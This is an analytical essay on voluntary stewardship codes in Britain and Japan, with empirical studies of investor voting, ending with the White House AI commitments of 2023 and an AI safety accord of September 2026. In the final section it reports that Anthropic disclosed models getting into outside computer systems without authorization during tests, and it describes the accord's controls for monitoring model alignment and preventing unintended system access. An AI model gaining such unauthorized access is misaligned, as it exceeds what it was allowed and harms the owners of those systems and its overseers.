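Companies were much more critical. Schroders' *Unthinking stewardship real influence takes more than ticking a box* cites a 2022 survey of the chairs of FTSE 100 companies, Britain's largest, which found a consensus that engagement was "no longer working". The chairs accused asset managers of box-ticking in stewardship and voting. Chairs are not neutral, and one who has just lost a fifth of the vote on executive pay may prefer to believe that the shareholders had not read the proposal. Still, investors and companies disagreed about whether their meetings were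 any good.

### Burden and growth

The reports took a lot of work. In Tilba and colleagues' interviews, five smaller managers and some asset owners said they felt overwhelmed and feared spending more time on documents than on engagement. Larger firms did not seem to struggle. Some interviewees also doubted that the intended audience read the reports.

By then the political mood was changing, which Cheffins and Reddy attribute to worries that regulation was discouraging companies from listing their shares in London. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets, relaxed some of its listing rules in 2021 and overhauled them in 2024. In 2023 the Conservative government updated the FRC's remit to make explicit its role in promoting economic growth and competitiveness. The FRC's chief executive responded that the coming review of the code would support stewardship outcomes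 "in a proportionate way".

The FRC began that review in February 2024. In September, the governance magazine Board Agenda reported that the Capital Markets Industry Taskforce, led by London Stock Exchange chief executive Julia Hoggett, had written the FRC an open letter. The taskforce wanted the FRC to go back to comply or explain, cut the twelve principles to five, and stop asking investors to show what they were doing about risks to the whole system. It also wanted the code to change the perception that investors who don't vote at annual meetings are poor stewards.

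Part of this was about paperwork, but the request about voting was about conduct. An investor can write a shorter report and still vote at every meeting. The voting request would have lowered the standard for all investors, including those with the resources to vote.

The FRC had already made interim cuts that summer. It reduced what owners and managers had to disclose unless they had something material to report, reasoning that much of the information hardly changed from year to year. The new wording said investors should work together "where necessary", a phrase the principle on collaboration had contained since 2020. The Institutional Investors Group on Climate Change feared the phrase would turn collaboration into a last resort.

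Board Agenda also reported that the FRC had abandoned its attempt to develop a performance indicator for the effectiveness of stewardship. This was a bigger retreat than the cuts, because an indicator would have directly addressed Kingman's criticism.

Such a measure would be difficult. Suppose thirty investors press an oil company to publish a climate plan, and it does. Each can describe this as an outcome of its engagement, but perhaps only one of them persuaded the board, or perhaps the company had already decided to publish the plan. Tilba and colleagues' interviewees had trouble saying what a good outcome was, and they marked most of their engagements as "ongoing". A crude indicator might have been worse than none, since managers would have picked easy requests to score well. But without one, the FRC had only reports, surveys and its own impressions.

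### The 2026 code

The FRC consulted on a new code from November 2024 to February 2025. Its *Feedback statement* (2025) reports 182 written responses, about two-thirds of them from asset managers, asset owners and service providers, the kinds of organisation that sign the code. Most respondents supported the changes, but some feared that the FRC would lower its standards as it cut back reporting. The code took effect on 1 January 2026. Japan also streamlined its code in 2025.

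The new UK code has six principles for owners and managers. The FRC's *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026* sets out who must report on which:

| Principle | Invests directly | Uses outside managers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrating stewardship and investment | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Promoting well-functioning markets | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Engagement | Yes | Optional |
| 4. Exercising rights and responsibilities | Yes | Optional, unless it keeps the votes |
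| 5. Selecting and overseeing managers | No | Yes |
| 6. Monitoring service providers | Yes | Yes |

This division addresses a problem with the old reports. Pension funds had been filling theirs with case studies of engagements that their managers had carried out and had also described in their own reports. Readers learned almost nothing about how the funds supervised those managers. A fund may still include such case studies, but its main task under the new code is to explain how it chose and monitored its manager.

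Signatories now submit a Policy and Context Disclosure every four years, or sooner if it no longer matches what they do, and an Activities and Outcomes Report every year. The disclosure covers the organisation, its governance and resources, policies, conflicts of interest and dialogue with clients, and the report covers the past twelve months. Signatories may combine the two in one document. The governing body must approve both, and the chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign them.

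The FRC dropped the separate outcome heading because results often take several years, and it didn't want investors to chase quick ones just to have something to report. That worry is sensible, since a manager that starts pressing a company in March to replace a weak chairman may have no outcome to report by December. In the draft code, the FRC instead asked for examples of engagement with an explanation of "progress towards objectives or outcomes". But progress is easier to claim than an outcome, because a manager can report constructive dialogue four years in a row while the chairman stays in the job.

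The FRC also dropped the separate principle on escalation and moved escalation and collaboration into the wider reporting on engagement. The draft asked signatories to explain how they had escalated "where you have done so". An investor that never puts more pressure on a company could satisfy that wording without explaining why it doesn't.

The FRC gave the taskforce only some of what it wanted. It kept "apply and explain", a principle on risks to the whole market, and its own assessment of reports. It also dropped its proposal to let signatories meet the requirements by linking to other documents, because many readers valued having everything in one place.

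### A year in which nobody could fail

The FRC then suspended the assessment for existing signatories. Any that submitted a renewal report in 2026 would stay on the list regardless of the report's quality. New applicants still had to pass the assessment. The FRC planned to resume assessing existing signatories in 2027, and those that reported in autumn 2026 would keep their place until autumn 2027.

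The FRC presented 2026 as a year for experimenting with the new format. Its feedback statement also gives a more practical reason: respondents had asked for feedback, more time or some transitional arrangement because signatory status was commercially sensitive. The requests show that the threat of removal mattered, since a manager that lost its status could lose business. That threat also gave signatories a strong reason to ask for a year without risk.

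The FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026) counts 290 signatories in July. Of these, 191 had reported under the new code, and the others stayed on the list because of their last report under the old one. The 191 included six new asset managers, but nearly all the rest were existing signatories that could not have failed. The figure therefore shows how many reports were received but little about their quality.

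About 70% of signatories had shortened their reports, with an average cut of 20%. When it published the code, the FRC (2025) had predicted cuts of 20% to 30% with no loss of quality, and the FRC (2026) repeated the prediction in its annual report as "early evidence". The prediction about length has come true, at the bottom of the range. This is a modest change, though it helps the people who write the reports.

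In November, the FRC (2026) published a review of the quality of the first reports. It found that engagement reporting remained strong, with case studies that explained what the signatory had contributed and what resulted. The FRC wanted signatories to pay more attention to how they oversee outside managers and service providers in practice. It had already identified the monitoring of service providers as a weak area in 2021.

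That weakness matters more than its place in the review suggests, because the code relies on asset owners to read managers' reports, reward good managers and drop bad ones. Asset owners who say little about how they supervise managers are either supervising them well and describing it badly, or not doing much. The FRC now plans to talk to each signatory about its reporting once every three years.

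### The end of the road

Cheffins and Reddy think that the code has no future as a way of getting shareholders to engage. The FRC's short codes of 2010 and 2012 did not work, and its long, detailed code of 2020 apparently did not either. Now the FRC has gone back to a short one. They argue that if a future FRC lengthens the code again and promises more engagement, nobody should believe it. They conclude that "other catalysts will be required".

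Four of the previous twelve principles were about engaging with companies and using shareholder rights, and two of the remaining six are directly about shareholder activism, so the share is still a third. This weakens the argument they base on the FRC halving the number of principles and keeping only two about activism. Their point about outcomes is stronger. Reporting on results was the main thing that set the 2020 code apart from its predecessors, and the FRC loosened it after about four years of reports.

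They also call the evidence on the 2020 code "fragmentary", which limits their own verdict as well as the FRC's. Nobody has shown whether the 2020 code increased engagement. After fifteen years, though, it seems fair to expect those who say the code works to provide the evidence, particularly when managers earn so little from engagement. The FRC's best evidence is a survey of applicants, and the FRC has abandoned the measure that might have produced better evidence.

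The FRC now makes a more modest claim. The 2010 code aimed to improve the quality of engagement between investors and companies. The 2026 code offers transparency about how investors practise stewardship, and the FRC stresses that it does not tell anyone how to invest. A code can provide this transparency even if Cheffins and Reddy are right. A pension fund that wants an active steward can compare two managers' reports and choose the manager that does more. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace schemes, has encouraged all of them to sign up, which could lead more funds to make this comparison.

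To make the code useful without expecting managers to act against their interests, Reddy (2021) suggested that future versions focus on the kinds of engagement investors already do, such as pressing many companies on risks to the whole market. The 2026 code keeps that principle, against the taskforce's wishes, so it can still be useful for some kinds of engagement.

In *Stewardship revisited* (2025), Tom Gosling, a governance specialist who supports the revision, thought the draft had struck about the right balance. He welcomed shorter reports and a definition centered on value for clients, because he believed the emphasis on social goals had put investors off British markets without doing society much good. But he thought the FRC had cut too much from the policy disclosure. He argued that clients need to know how a manager thinks about escalation, even in a year when the manager has not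 escalated anything.

Gosling disagreed with the FRC mainly over assessed admission, which he wanted to abolish. The FRC says it judges reporting, not stewardship, and he doubts it could judge stewardship without far more intrusive supervision. Yet clients who require signatory status in their tenders treat the FRC's approval as a mark of quality. He argues that if there is a real market for stewardship, asset owners and their consultants can spot a bad report themselves.

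He is right about how clients use the list, but his remedy is risky. In 2021 the FRC refused a third of applicants for faults that any attentive client could have found. The refused applicants included 57 asset managers, most of which presumably had clients. If the FRC stopped checking, funds that already read the reports would continue to do so, but funds that use the list instead would have nothing to rely on.

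## Japan's code and the publication of votes

Investors sign Japan's code by publishing a statement and notifying the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which adds them to its list without an assessment. Since 2017, the code has asked them to publish how they voted at each company in which they hold shares. Voting is only part of stewardship, but a published vote is much easier to check than an investor's claim that a meeting with a company was constructive. Japanese companies have had to publish the results of their shareholder votes since 2010, so researchers can compare opposition to management before and after the 2017 change.

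### A British text with a different purpose

The experts who drafted the 2014 code translated the seven British principles and then considered what to change in each. Goto shows that Japanese reformers thought shareholders had let managements settle for too little profit, whereas Walker had worried about excessive risk-taking.

Traditionally, a Japanese company's banks and business partners held much of its stock, often the majority, and supported its managers to keep its business. Many domestic institutions had similar ties. A life insurer might run the pension fund of a company whose shares it owned, or a fund manager might belong to a bank that lent to the company. If such an institution voted against the chief executive, it could lose a contract worth more than any rise in the shares. Foreign investors seldom had this problem. Goto writes that the code was meant to make domestic institutions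 behave like foreign ones.

He cites an international study by Marco Becht and co-authors that suggests how passive the domestic institutions were. In other countries, activist hedge funds were more likely to target a company if domestic institutions owned more of it, but in Japan they were less likely to.

The idea of a Japanese code came from Takeshi Niinami, then chief executive of the convenience-store chain Lawson, who proposed it to a government council in March 2013. He wanted "outspoken shareholders" to press companies to replace outdated businesses. The economy minister, Akira Amari, disagreed. He thought investors were already too impatient, and that companies dependent on research could not prosper if people who had only just bought shares could take years of accumulated profit. Niinami replied that Japanese companies were supposedly managed for the long term, yet their return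 on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) had not risen in the long term.

Amari's side seems to have influenced the wording. The code's stated aim includes the "sustainable growth" of companies, and its principles are gentler than the British ones. They left out escalation and joint action, and instead called for investors to reach a common understanding with the company. The word "monitor" appears only in the English version, while under the Japanese original investors should properly grasp a company's circumstances.

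Goto argues that Niinami's side still won, and that the soft wording was a compromise to appease opponents. His evidence is mostly what the government did next. It pushed companies to appoint independent directors and to justify the shares they held in one another, and in 2017 it revised the code to put more pressure on managements. His inference is reasonable, though it relies on later events to explain what the drafters wanted in 2014. If he is right, a rise in votes against management is roughly what the code was meant to achieve.

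### The regulator and the state pension fund

Accepting the code is voluntary, but the FSA uses its list of signatories to encourage investors to do so. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Status and Issues on Stewardship Code* (2019), the number of signatories grew from 127 in 2014 to 269 in September 2019. The December 2018 edition of the list also had separate columns showing whether each signatory published its voting results, the reasons for its votes and a report on its stewardship (Financial Services Agency, 2018). The FSA did not grade these documents, but anyone could see which ones a signatory had not published.

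Signing the code was voluntary, but its sponsor, the FSA, also supervises banks, insurers and fund managers, which have good reason to avoid displeasing it. Most of the major trust banks and insurers signed. (A Japanese trust bank combines ordinary banking with managing and safekeeping other people's assets.) Most company pension funds, which the FSA does not supervise, did not sign.

The Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), which invests the reserves of the public pension system, is Japan's largest asset owner and the fund managers' biggest client. In June 2017 it published its own principles on stewardship and voting, and it too asked its managers to publish their votes at each company. Kerrie Waring, then head of the International Corporate Governance Network, an investors' association, wrote in Board Agenda that year that the code owed its success partly to GPIF's leadership.

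GPIF was the kind of attentive client that the British code had relied on. A manager that wants to keep a large public mandate can't easily refuse GPIF's request to publish its votes. But GPIF is a state body, so its pressure is not good evidence that private clients would do the same. GPIF also made its request in the same year that the FSA changed the code, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

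### Votes in public

Under the 2014 code, a signatory could publish its vote totals without disclosing individual votes. It might report that it had opposed 12% of all director elections, but a client could not tell from this whether any of those votes were at companies that borrowed from the signatory's parent bank.

The drafters had left out company-by-company disclosure because industry and some investors objected. A council of the Financial Services Agency (FSA) proposed it again in November 2016, and the revised code of May 2017 included it. Signatories should now publish their vote on each agenda item at each company, or explain why they do not. The same revision asked managers to strengthen their safeguards against conflicts of interest, for example with independent committees on voting. It also asked them to publish evaluations of their own stewardship, as the FSA (2017) noted in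 its replies to the public consultation.

Opponents had argued that publishing votes would lead investors to vote by formula, which would spoil their conversations with companies. The objection is serious because formulaic votes are easier to defend. A manager that opposes every chief executive whose company earns less than a 5% return on equity can simply cite the rule, but a manager that supports a company earning 4% because it has just built a factory has to explain why. The council overrode the objection because it was more worried about conflicts of interest at financial groups.

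Some institutions moved quickly. Hinks (2017), in *Japan's investors prepare to report on voting practices*, reported within about a week of the revision that Sumitomo Mitsui Trust, the country's largest investment manager, and the insurer Dai-ichi Life planned to publish their records. The FSA's figures show how far the practice spread:

| Type of signatory | Published votes company by company, December 2016 | September 2019 | Also gave reasons, September 2019 |
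|---|---|---|---|
| Trust banks | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| Investment managers | 9% | 51% | 16% |
| Insurers | 0% | 74% | 26% |

In September 2019, 119 of the 269 signatories (44%) published individual votes. Another 48 published only totals, and the remaining 102 gave an explanation or disclosed nothing. The 44% figure understates the change because the list includes pension funds that leave voting to their managers and firms that only provide services. Forty signatories gave reasons for their votes, twice as many as nine months earlier, though many explained only their votes against.

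Two of the four largest life insurers, Nippon Life and Meiji Yasuda, had not decided to publish individual votes by April 2018. Nippon Life had instead set up an advisory council of one independent director, two academics and a lawyer to oversee its voting. Goto thinks such a council could deal with conflicts of interest if it does its job. He also notes that both insurers belong to their policyholders, who therefore share in the profits from any business the insurers do with the companies they invest in. But policyholders have to rely on the insurer's own account of whether the council is working.

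Goto gives two early examples of votes that would have been surprising a few years earlier. In December 2016 Mitsubishi UFJ Trust Bank voted against re-electing directors of Mitsubishi Motors, a member of the same business group. In June 2017 Mizuho Trust Bank supported a shareholder's proposal that the management of its parent company opposed. The first vote came before the new rule, but after the FSA's council had proposed it. Two votes can't establish a trend, but readers couldn't identify votes like these from totals alone.

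### After 2014: lenders and non-lenders

Tsukioka (2020), in *The impact of Japan's stewardship code on shareholder voting*, tested whether the original code changed how institutions voted. Few institutions had published their votes before 2014, so Tsukioka inferred them from each company's ownership and overall voting results. The working paper of the same title uses 15,091 annual observations on 3,601 non-financial companies from 2010 to 2016. It compares opposition to top managers before and after the code, at companies with returns on equity below and above their industry's median, and according to how much of the company each kind of investor owned.

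Many signatories had said in their voting policies that they would oppose the managers of low-profit companies. If the code made trust banks more demanding, opposition should therefore have risen most at low-profit companies in which trust banks held more shares.

The figures below are sums of the working paper's estimates. They show how many percentage points of extra opposition a low-profit company's chief executive received for each 1% of the shares held by an investor of that kind. A minus sign means less opposition.

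| Shareholder | Before the code | After the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trust banks that signed and did not lend to the company | −0.43 | +0.19 |
| Trust banks that signed and lent to it | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Insurers that signed and did not lend to it | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Pension funds | +0.94 | +1.93 |
| Foreign investors | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Ordinary banks | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Other companies | −0.05 | −0.06 |

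Trust banks without loans to the company began to oppose management. Those with loans hardly changed, and Tsukioka argues that they had more to lose by offending a borrower than to gain from a vote. Ordinary banks and other companies, which the code did not cover, continued to support management.

The contrast between lenders and non-lenders is the best evidence in the study. If chief executives at low-profit companies had become worse, or if opposing them had become fashionable, the trust banks that were also lenders should have turned against them too. Lenders may know more about a company and have good reasons to support its managers, but that would have been true before 2014 as well.

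The result for insurers is less certain because it differs between versions of the paper. In the working paper, insurers that had signed the code became more critical whether or not they lent to the company. The 2020 version reports this change only for insurers that did not lend, which fits the conflict-of-interest explanation better.

The effect was also small. Signatory trust banks without loans held about 0.2% of the average company, and signatory insurers without loans about 1.8%. Together, their change in voting would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to the vote against the chief executive of a low-profit company with average holdings. The average vote against a chief executive in the whole sample was 3%. The study may understate the effect because it leaves out shares in trust accounts, many of which trust banks probably manage for clients.

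The figure for pension funds shows a problem with the method. An investor with 1% of the shares has about 1% of the votes, or slightly more if other shareholders don't vote, so it cannot produce 1.93% of opposition on its own. Other shareholders at the companies in which pension funds held shares must also have been voting against management, and the estimate for pension funds includes some of their votes. The estimates for the other investors in the table could have the same problem.

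Opposition rose at low-profit companies by nearly 0.8 percentage points more than at other companies even where signatory trust banks held no shares, so the change extended beyond those banks. Foreign investors also became tougher, although they were not the code's main target. Japan's 2015 corporate governance code for companies may have contributed, as may the voting adviser ISS's rule of opposing top managers whose companies averaged less than a 5% return on equity over five years without improving. Tsukioka got similar results using ISS's threshold to identify low-profit companies, so it is hard to separate investors who followed the code from those who followed ISS in this study.

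### After 2017: domestic and foreign investors

The second study, on the publication of votes, is *The Differential Effect of Regulatory Signals on Shareholder Dissent* (Uchida and Yoshikawa, 2025). It examined director elections at Japan's largest listed companies before and after the 2017 revision. The sample covered 7,887 proposals on 5,051 directors at 495 companies (Waseda University, *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability*, 2025).

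Opposition to directors rose after the revision, especially at companies where domestic institutions held more of the shares. It changed little where foreign institutions held more. The rise was strongest when the company was performing badly or a candidate's independence was in doubt, which suggests that domestic institutions were not just opposing more directors to look tough.

The university calls the increase significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The FSA's 2019 figures give a better idea of its size. They come from the electronic voting platform ICJ, which about 1,000 listed companies use, and show the average percentage of votes that each group cast against management's proposals or withheld at meetings each June:

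| Investors and proposals | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, all proposals | 8.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Foreign, all proposals | 10.2 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Domestic, anti-takeover measures | 48.0 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| Foreign, anti-takeover measures | 90.8 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 84.5 | 84.4 |

Anti-takeover measures make it harder for an outsider to buy a company against its managers' wishes, so votes on them are a good test of whether an investor sides with managers. Between 2016 and 2018, opposition to these measures rose by 29 percentage points among domestic institutions and by three among foreign ones. Across all proposals, opposition rose by two percentage points among domestic institutions and barely changed among foreign ones. Domestic institutions had become about as critical as foreign ones,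 which Goto says was the code's purpose.

The figures also show that domestic opposition fell in 2014, the year the code arrived. Opposition from foreign investors fell too, so the proposals may have been less objectionable that year. The original code did not produce a general shareholder revolt, but Tsukioka's finding can still be right, since it concerns the top managers of low-profit companies.

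The rise after 2017 has other possible explanations. Domestic opposition had already begun to rise in 2016, before the revision. The revised code changed several things besides disclosure, and GPIF was pressing its managers in the same months. Waring noted that votes against management on controversial issues also rose in Britain in 2017, where the code had not changed. Companies with many foreign shareholders may have dealt with their weakest directors earlier, leaving less for anyone to oppose. None of these explains very well why domestic and foreign investors diverged so sharply on anti-takeover measures. Part of the reason may be that foreign investors already opposed most of these measures, so their opposition had less room to grow.

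Uchida and Yoshikawa argue that domestic institutions respond to what Japanese regulators appear to want because they depend on those regulators for their legitimacy. Foreign institutions depend on them less. Embarrassment at being seen has little to do with this explanation. Waseda University's *株主総会での議決権行使の開示ルール改正の影響* (2025), the Japanese announcement of the study, adds that earlier research in the United States had not found that disclosure rules changed how institutions voted.

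If this explanation is correct, publishing votes worked in Japan because a powerful regulator had made clear what it wanted from investors. The same disclosure might do little where investors didn't care what the regulator thought, or where the regulator had no preference. The study can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the regulator's wishes, because every domestic institution faced both at once.

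### Whether companies improved

Neither study shows that more opposition made companies better. In its Japanese announcement, Waseda University leaves that question to future research. It notes that shareholders seldom defeat a board's proposal, but that a large vote against one may still prompt the company to make changes.

Shareholders still rarely defeat company proposals. In Computershare's *2025 Japan AGM Season Review* (2025), the highest vote against a director proposed by a company was 39%, and the highest against a pay proposal was 44.2%, both up from the year before. *Meeting Notes From Japan*, by the voting adviser Glass Lewis, describes an exception at Taiyo, whose president and chief executive failed to win a majority after the second-largest shareholder campaigned against the reappointment. That shareholder's campaign had a lot to do with the result, which can be explained without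 a stewardship code.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pressure from investors helps. Goto cites work by Hideaki Miyajima and colleagues, who found that Japanese companies with more foreign shareholders appointed more independent directors and earned higher returns on their assets. The researchers tried to rule out that foreigners had just bought shares in better companies. If domestic institutions now behave like foreign ones, they might have a similar effect. But foreign shareholders also talk to managers and sell their shares, and the research does not show how much their votes contributed.

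More votes against management may not reflect more careful thought. In an October 2018 survey by the Japan Investment Advisers Association, which the FSA reproduces, 39 of 94 managers with Japanese shares used a voting adviser. Thirteen of the 39 always or basically followed its recommendations. Eight said they did so when voting on their own parent companies, which is a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest. But an investor that simply copies an adviser's votes has done little to understand the company, and understanding the company was the Japanese code's main addition to the British principles.

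### What the code cannot reach

Goto's analysis dates from 2018, before either study appeared in its final form. He thought the early votes by trust banks suggested the code "may be more than a pipe dream", but he also identified several limits, most of which still apply.

The code's most basic limitation is that it doesn't cover many important shareholders. In Tsukioka's sample, other companies held an average of 28% of a company's shares, and ordinary banks held 3%. Trust banks and insurers that had signed the code together held less than 3%, excluding trust accounts. A code for institutional investors can do little about a business partner, such as a steel supplier, that votes for a customer's management to keep the customer's business. The government has instead tried to reduce these holdings through the governance code for companies.

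Another limit is that few clients scrutinise their managers' stewardship. GPIF can press its managers, but of Japan's 774 private pension funds, only three belonging to individual non-financial companies (Eisai, Panasonic and Secom) were signatories in April 2018. Some funds of financial companies and a few associations of funds had also signed. Goto says so few participate because most private funds are too small to hire stewardship staff, their members have little incentive to organise and check on them, and the FSA does not supervise them. The 2017 revision asked asset owners to do more, but the number of pension funds on the list of signatories rose only from 26 to 30.

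Some managers told the FSA they doubted that asset owners really wanted stewardship reports. Some asset owners had wrongly believed that signing the code would oblige them to vote and talk to companies themselves. Goto thinks that encouragement from the labor ministry, which oversees private pension funds, is crucial and that more regulation may be necessary.

He also questions whether the government's aim always suits the savers for whom investors are supposed to act. The revised code asks index funds to engage actively with companies. An index fund's clients chose it because it is cheap, and they might be better off if it spent nothing on engagement. The government wants index funds to engage anyway because it hopes for more profitable companies across the economy, which may be a good reason but does not follow from loyalty to clients.

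Each of these limits involves an investor that has no reason to act or a client that has no reason to check, and more detailed guidance would not give either of them one.

### The 2025 revision

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) has also come to see risks in detailed requirements. It revised the code again in March 2020, after its advisers had called for managers to give better reasons for their votes and for proxy advisers to employ enough staff and speak to companies. It did not revise the code in 2023 or 2024. In explaining the third revision, of June 2025, the FSA warned that further detailed requirements "may undermine the original purpose" of comply or explain, and that governance reform might lose its substance as a result.

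If a code has seven broad principles, an investor that departs from one can give a page of real reasons. If the code grows to seventy specific expectations, the investor has to write seventy answers, and will probably comply with most of the expectations only in form because that is quicker than explaining why it departs from them. Its clients then receive a longer statement with less thought in it.

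The FSA therefore streamlined the code for the first time, in the same year that Britain shortened its own. It removed, merged or simplified parts that it believed had become normal practice, but stressed that they still mattered. It also dropped the expectation of a review about every three years and said it would try to streamline the code further. This is sensible if the practices are well established, but some investors may follow them only because the code mentions them.

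Besides making cuts, the revision encouraged investors to approach companies together, which the 2014 principles had avoided mentioning. It also aimed to help companies find out who owns their shares, and the FSA's list now shows each institution's policy on answering requests for this information. During the consultation, some companies and investors told the FSA they were worried about how the other side would use the new provisions.

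In July 2026 Japan revised its governance code for companies. The Financial Services Agency's *Message to Institutional Investors Who Have Accepted the Stewardship Code* (2026) told signatories not to read the governance code mechanically, as a set of rules. It said they should assess a company's carefully tailored explanation constructively, and should not press the company to act merely by citing the code's wording. Opponents of publishing votes had predicted such formulaic behavior in 2017. The message does not show that publication caused it, but the agency evidently thought signatories needed the warning.

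Signatories had until the end of 2025 to update their statements to match the revised stewardship code. The Financial Services Agency's *Stewardship Code* (2026) lists show that 282 of 350 signatories had accepted the revision by that date, and 295 of 354 by 30 June. The other 59, including 51 investment managers, had accepted some version of the code since 2014 but not the current one. The agency keeps them on the list and marks the difference in a spreadsheet column, so a client who looks only at the total will overestimate support for the current code by a fifth.

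All the trust banks and insurers on the list have accepted the revision. The number of pension funds has risen to 89, nearly three times the 2018 figure. One of the 89 entries is a joint one that covered 285 member funds in May 2026. Joint membership probably spares small funds much of the work of signing, but each still needs someone to read what its managers report.

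## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, the Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven AI companies, the industry's first major promises to a government. Nine more companies signed later. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their promises, and the companies had no duty to report on progress. Nobody read what the companies published, as the FRC did with its signatories, or even recorded which of them had published anything, as Japan's FSA did.

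Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies had promised to do:

1. attack their own models to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming, using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about dangers with governments and with one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
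4. encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying rewards;
5. develop ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety;
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The sixth commitment did require public reports, but these were to be about the models, not about progress on the other seven commitments. The companies signed in three rounds:

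| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | Apple |

The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models that the commitments did not cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Without that change, there would have been little point in signing up companies like Adobe, which was unlikely to overtake OpenAI soon.

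The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The commitments are hard to check as written. In one, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which a company could claim to have done after hiring one person. Wang and colleagues broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a phrase from it, and scored all 16 companies on each. For model weights, for instance, they looked for evidence of cybersecurity, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights.

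The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, and used an AI search service to find more. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so companies could both meet and document most of them.

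The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This was one of the most important commitments for safety, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. With three indicators per company, the average comes to about eight points out of 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of them, out of a possible 15, so even the companies that published something documented only about half of what they had promised.

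### What a zero can mean

A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Suppose a company keeps its weights on isolated servers, lets only twelve engineers reach them and logs every access, but has published nothing about these measures. It scores zero out of three, the same as a company that leaves its weights on a shared drive. A company could also score zero because its published statement was too vague to count, or was so hard to find on its website that the researchers missed it.

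Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish, and companies may not be free to repeat what they have told a government. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. But a company can disclose that it has a program against insider threats without explaining how the program works, and five companies evidently disclosed something. Secrecy probably explains some of the eleven zeros but is unlikely to explain all of them.

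Other zeros may reflect a commitment that suited some signatories poorly. Every signatory accepted the same text, including companies that mostly build products on other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta and Stability AI released the weights of their main models for anyone to download, so they had only their unreleased models to protect.

A point can also mislead, because the scores, like the FRC's tiers, grade documents, and one good page about child safety may earn as much as a department of a hundred people. The researchers' automated search also covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so some points may reward work done before signing. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months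 after signing, partly so that outsiders can answer that question. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would be enough, and to fit the kind of company that signs them.

### Why the first to sign scored higher

The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed in July 2023, and they were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wang and colleagues report that earlier signatories and Forum members tended to score higher, but do not give a cause.

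Extra time explains little of the difference. The second group signed only two months after the first and had fifteen months before the cut-off. Apple had only five months, but the search for evidence went back to the start of 2023 for every company.

More likely, the White House went first to the companies that the commitments suited best. Most were large developers of general-purpose models, and they had staff who tested models and reported the results. Red-teaming a model for help with biological weapons makes obvious sense for OpenAI but much less for Salesforce, which mainly sells business software. If so, the early signatories may have both signed early and scored well because the commitments suited them.

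Membership of the Forum also helped companies' scores directly. Four of the 30 indicators are about sharing information, and two of those concern a forum or similar mechanism for doing so. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, was not among the top six, though one company is weak evidence.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of commitments, after a run of incidents had made the risks much less hypothetical than in 2023. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into outside computer systems without authorization during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

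Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

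Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the top six scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, did not sign this time.

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

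1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
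4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

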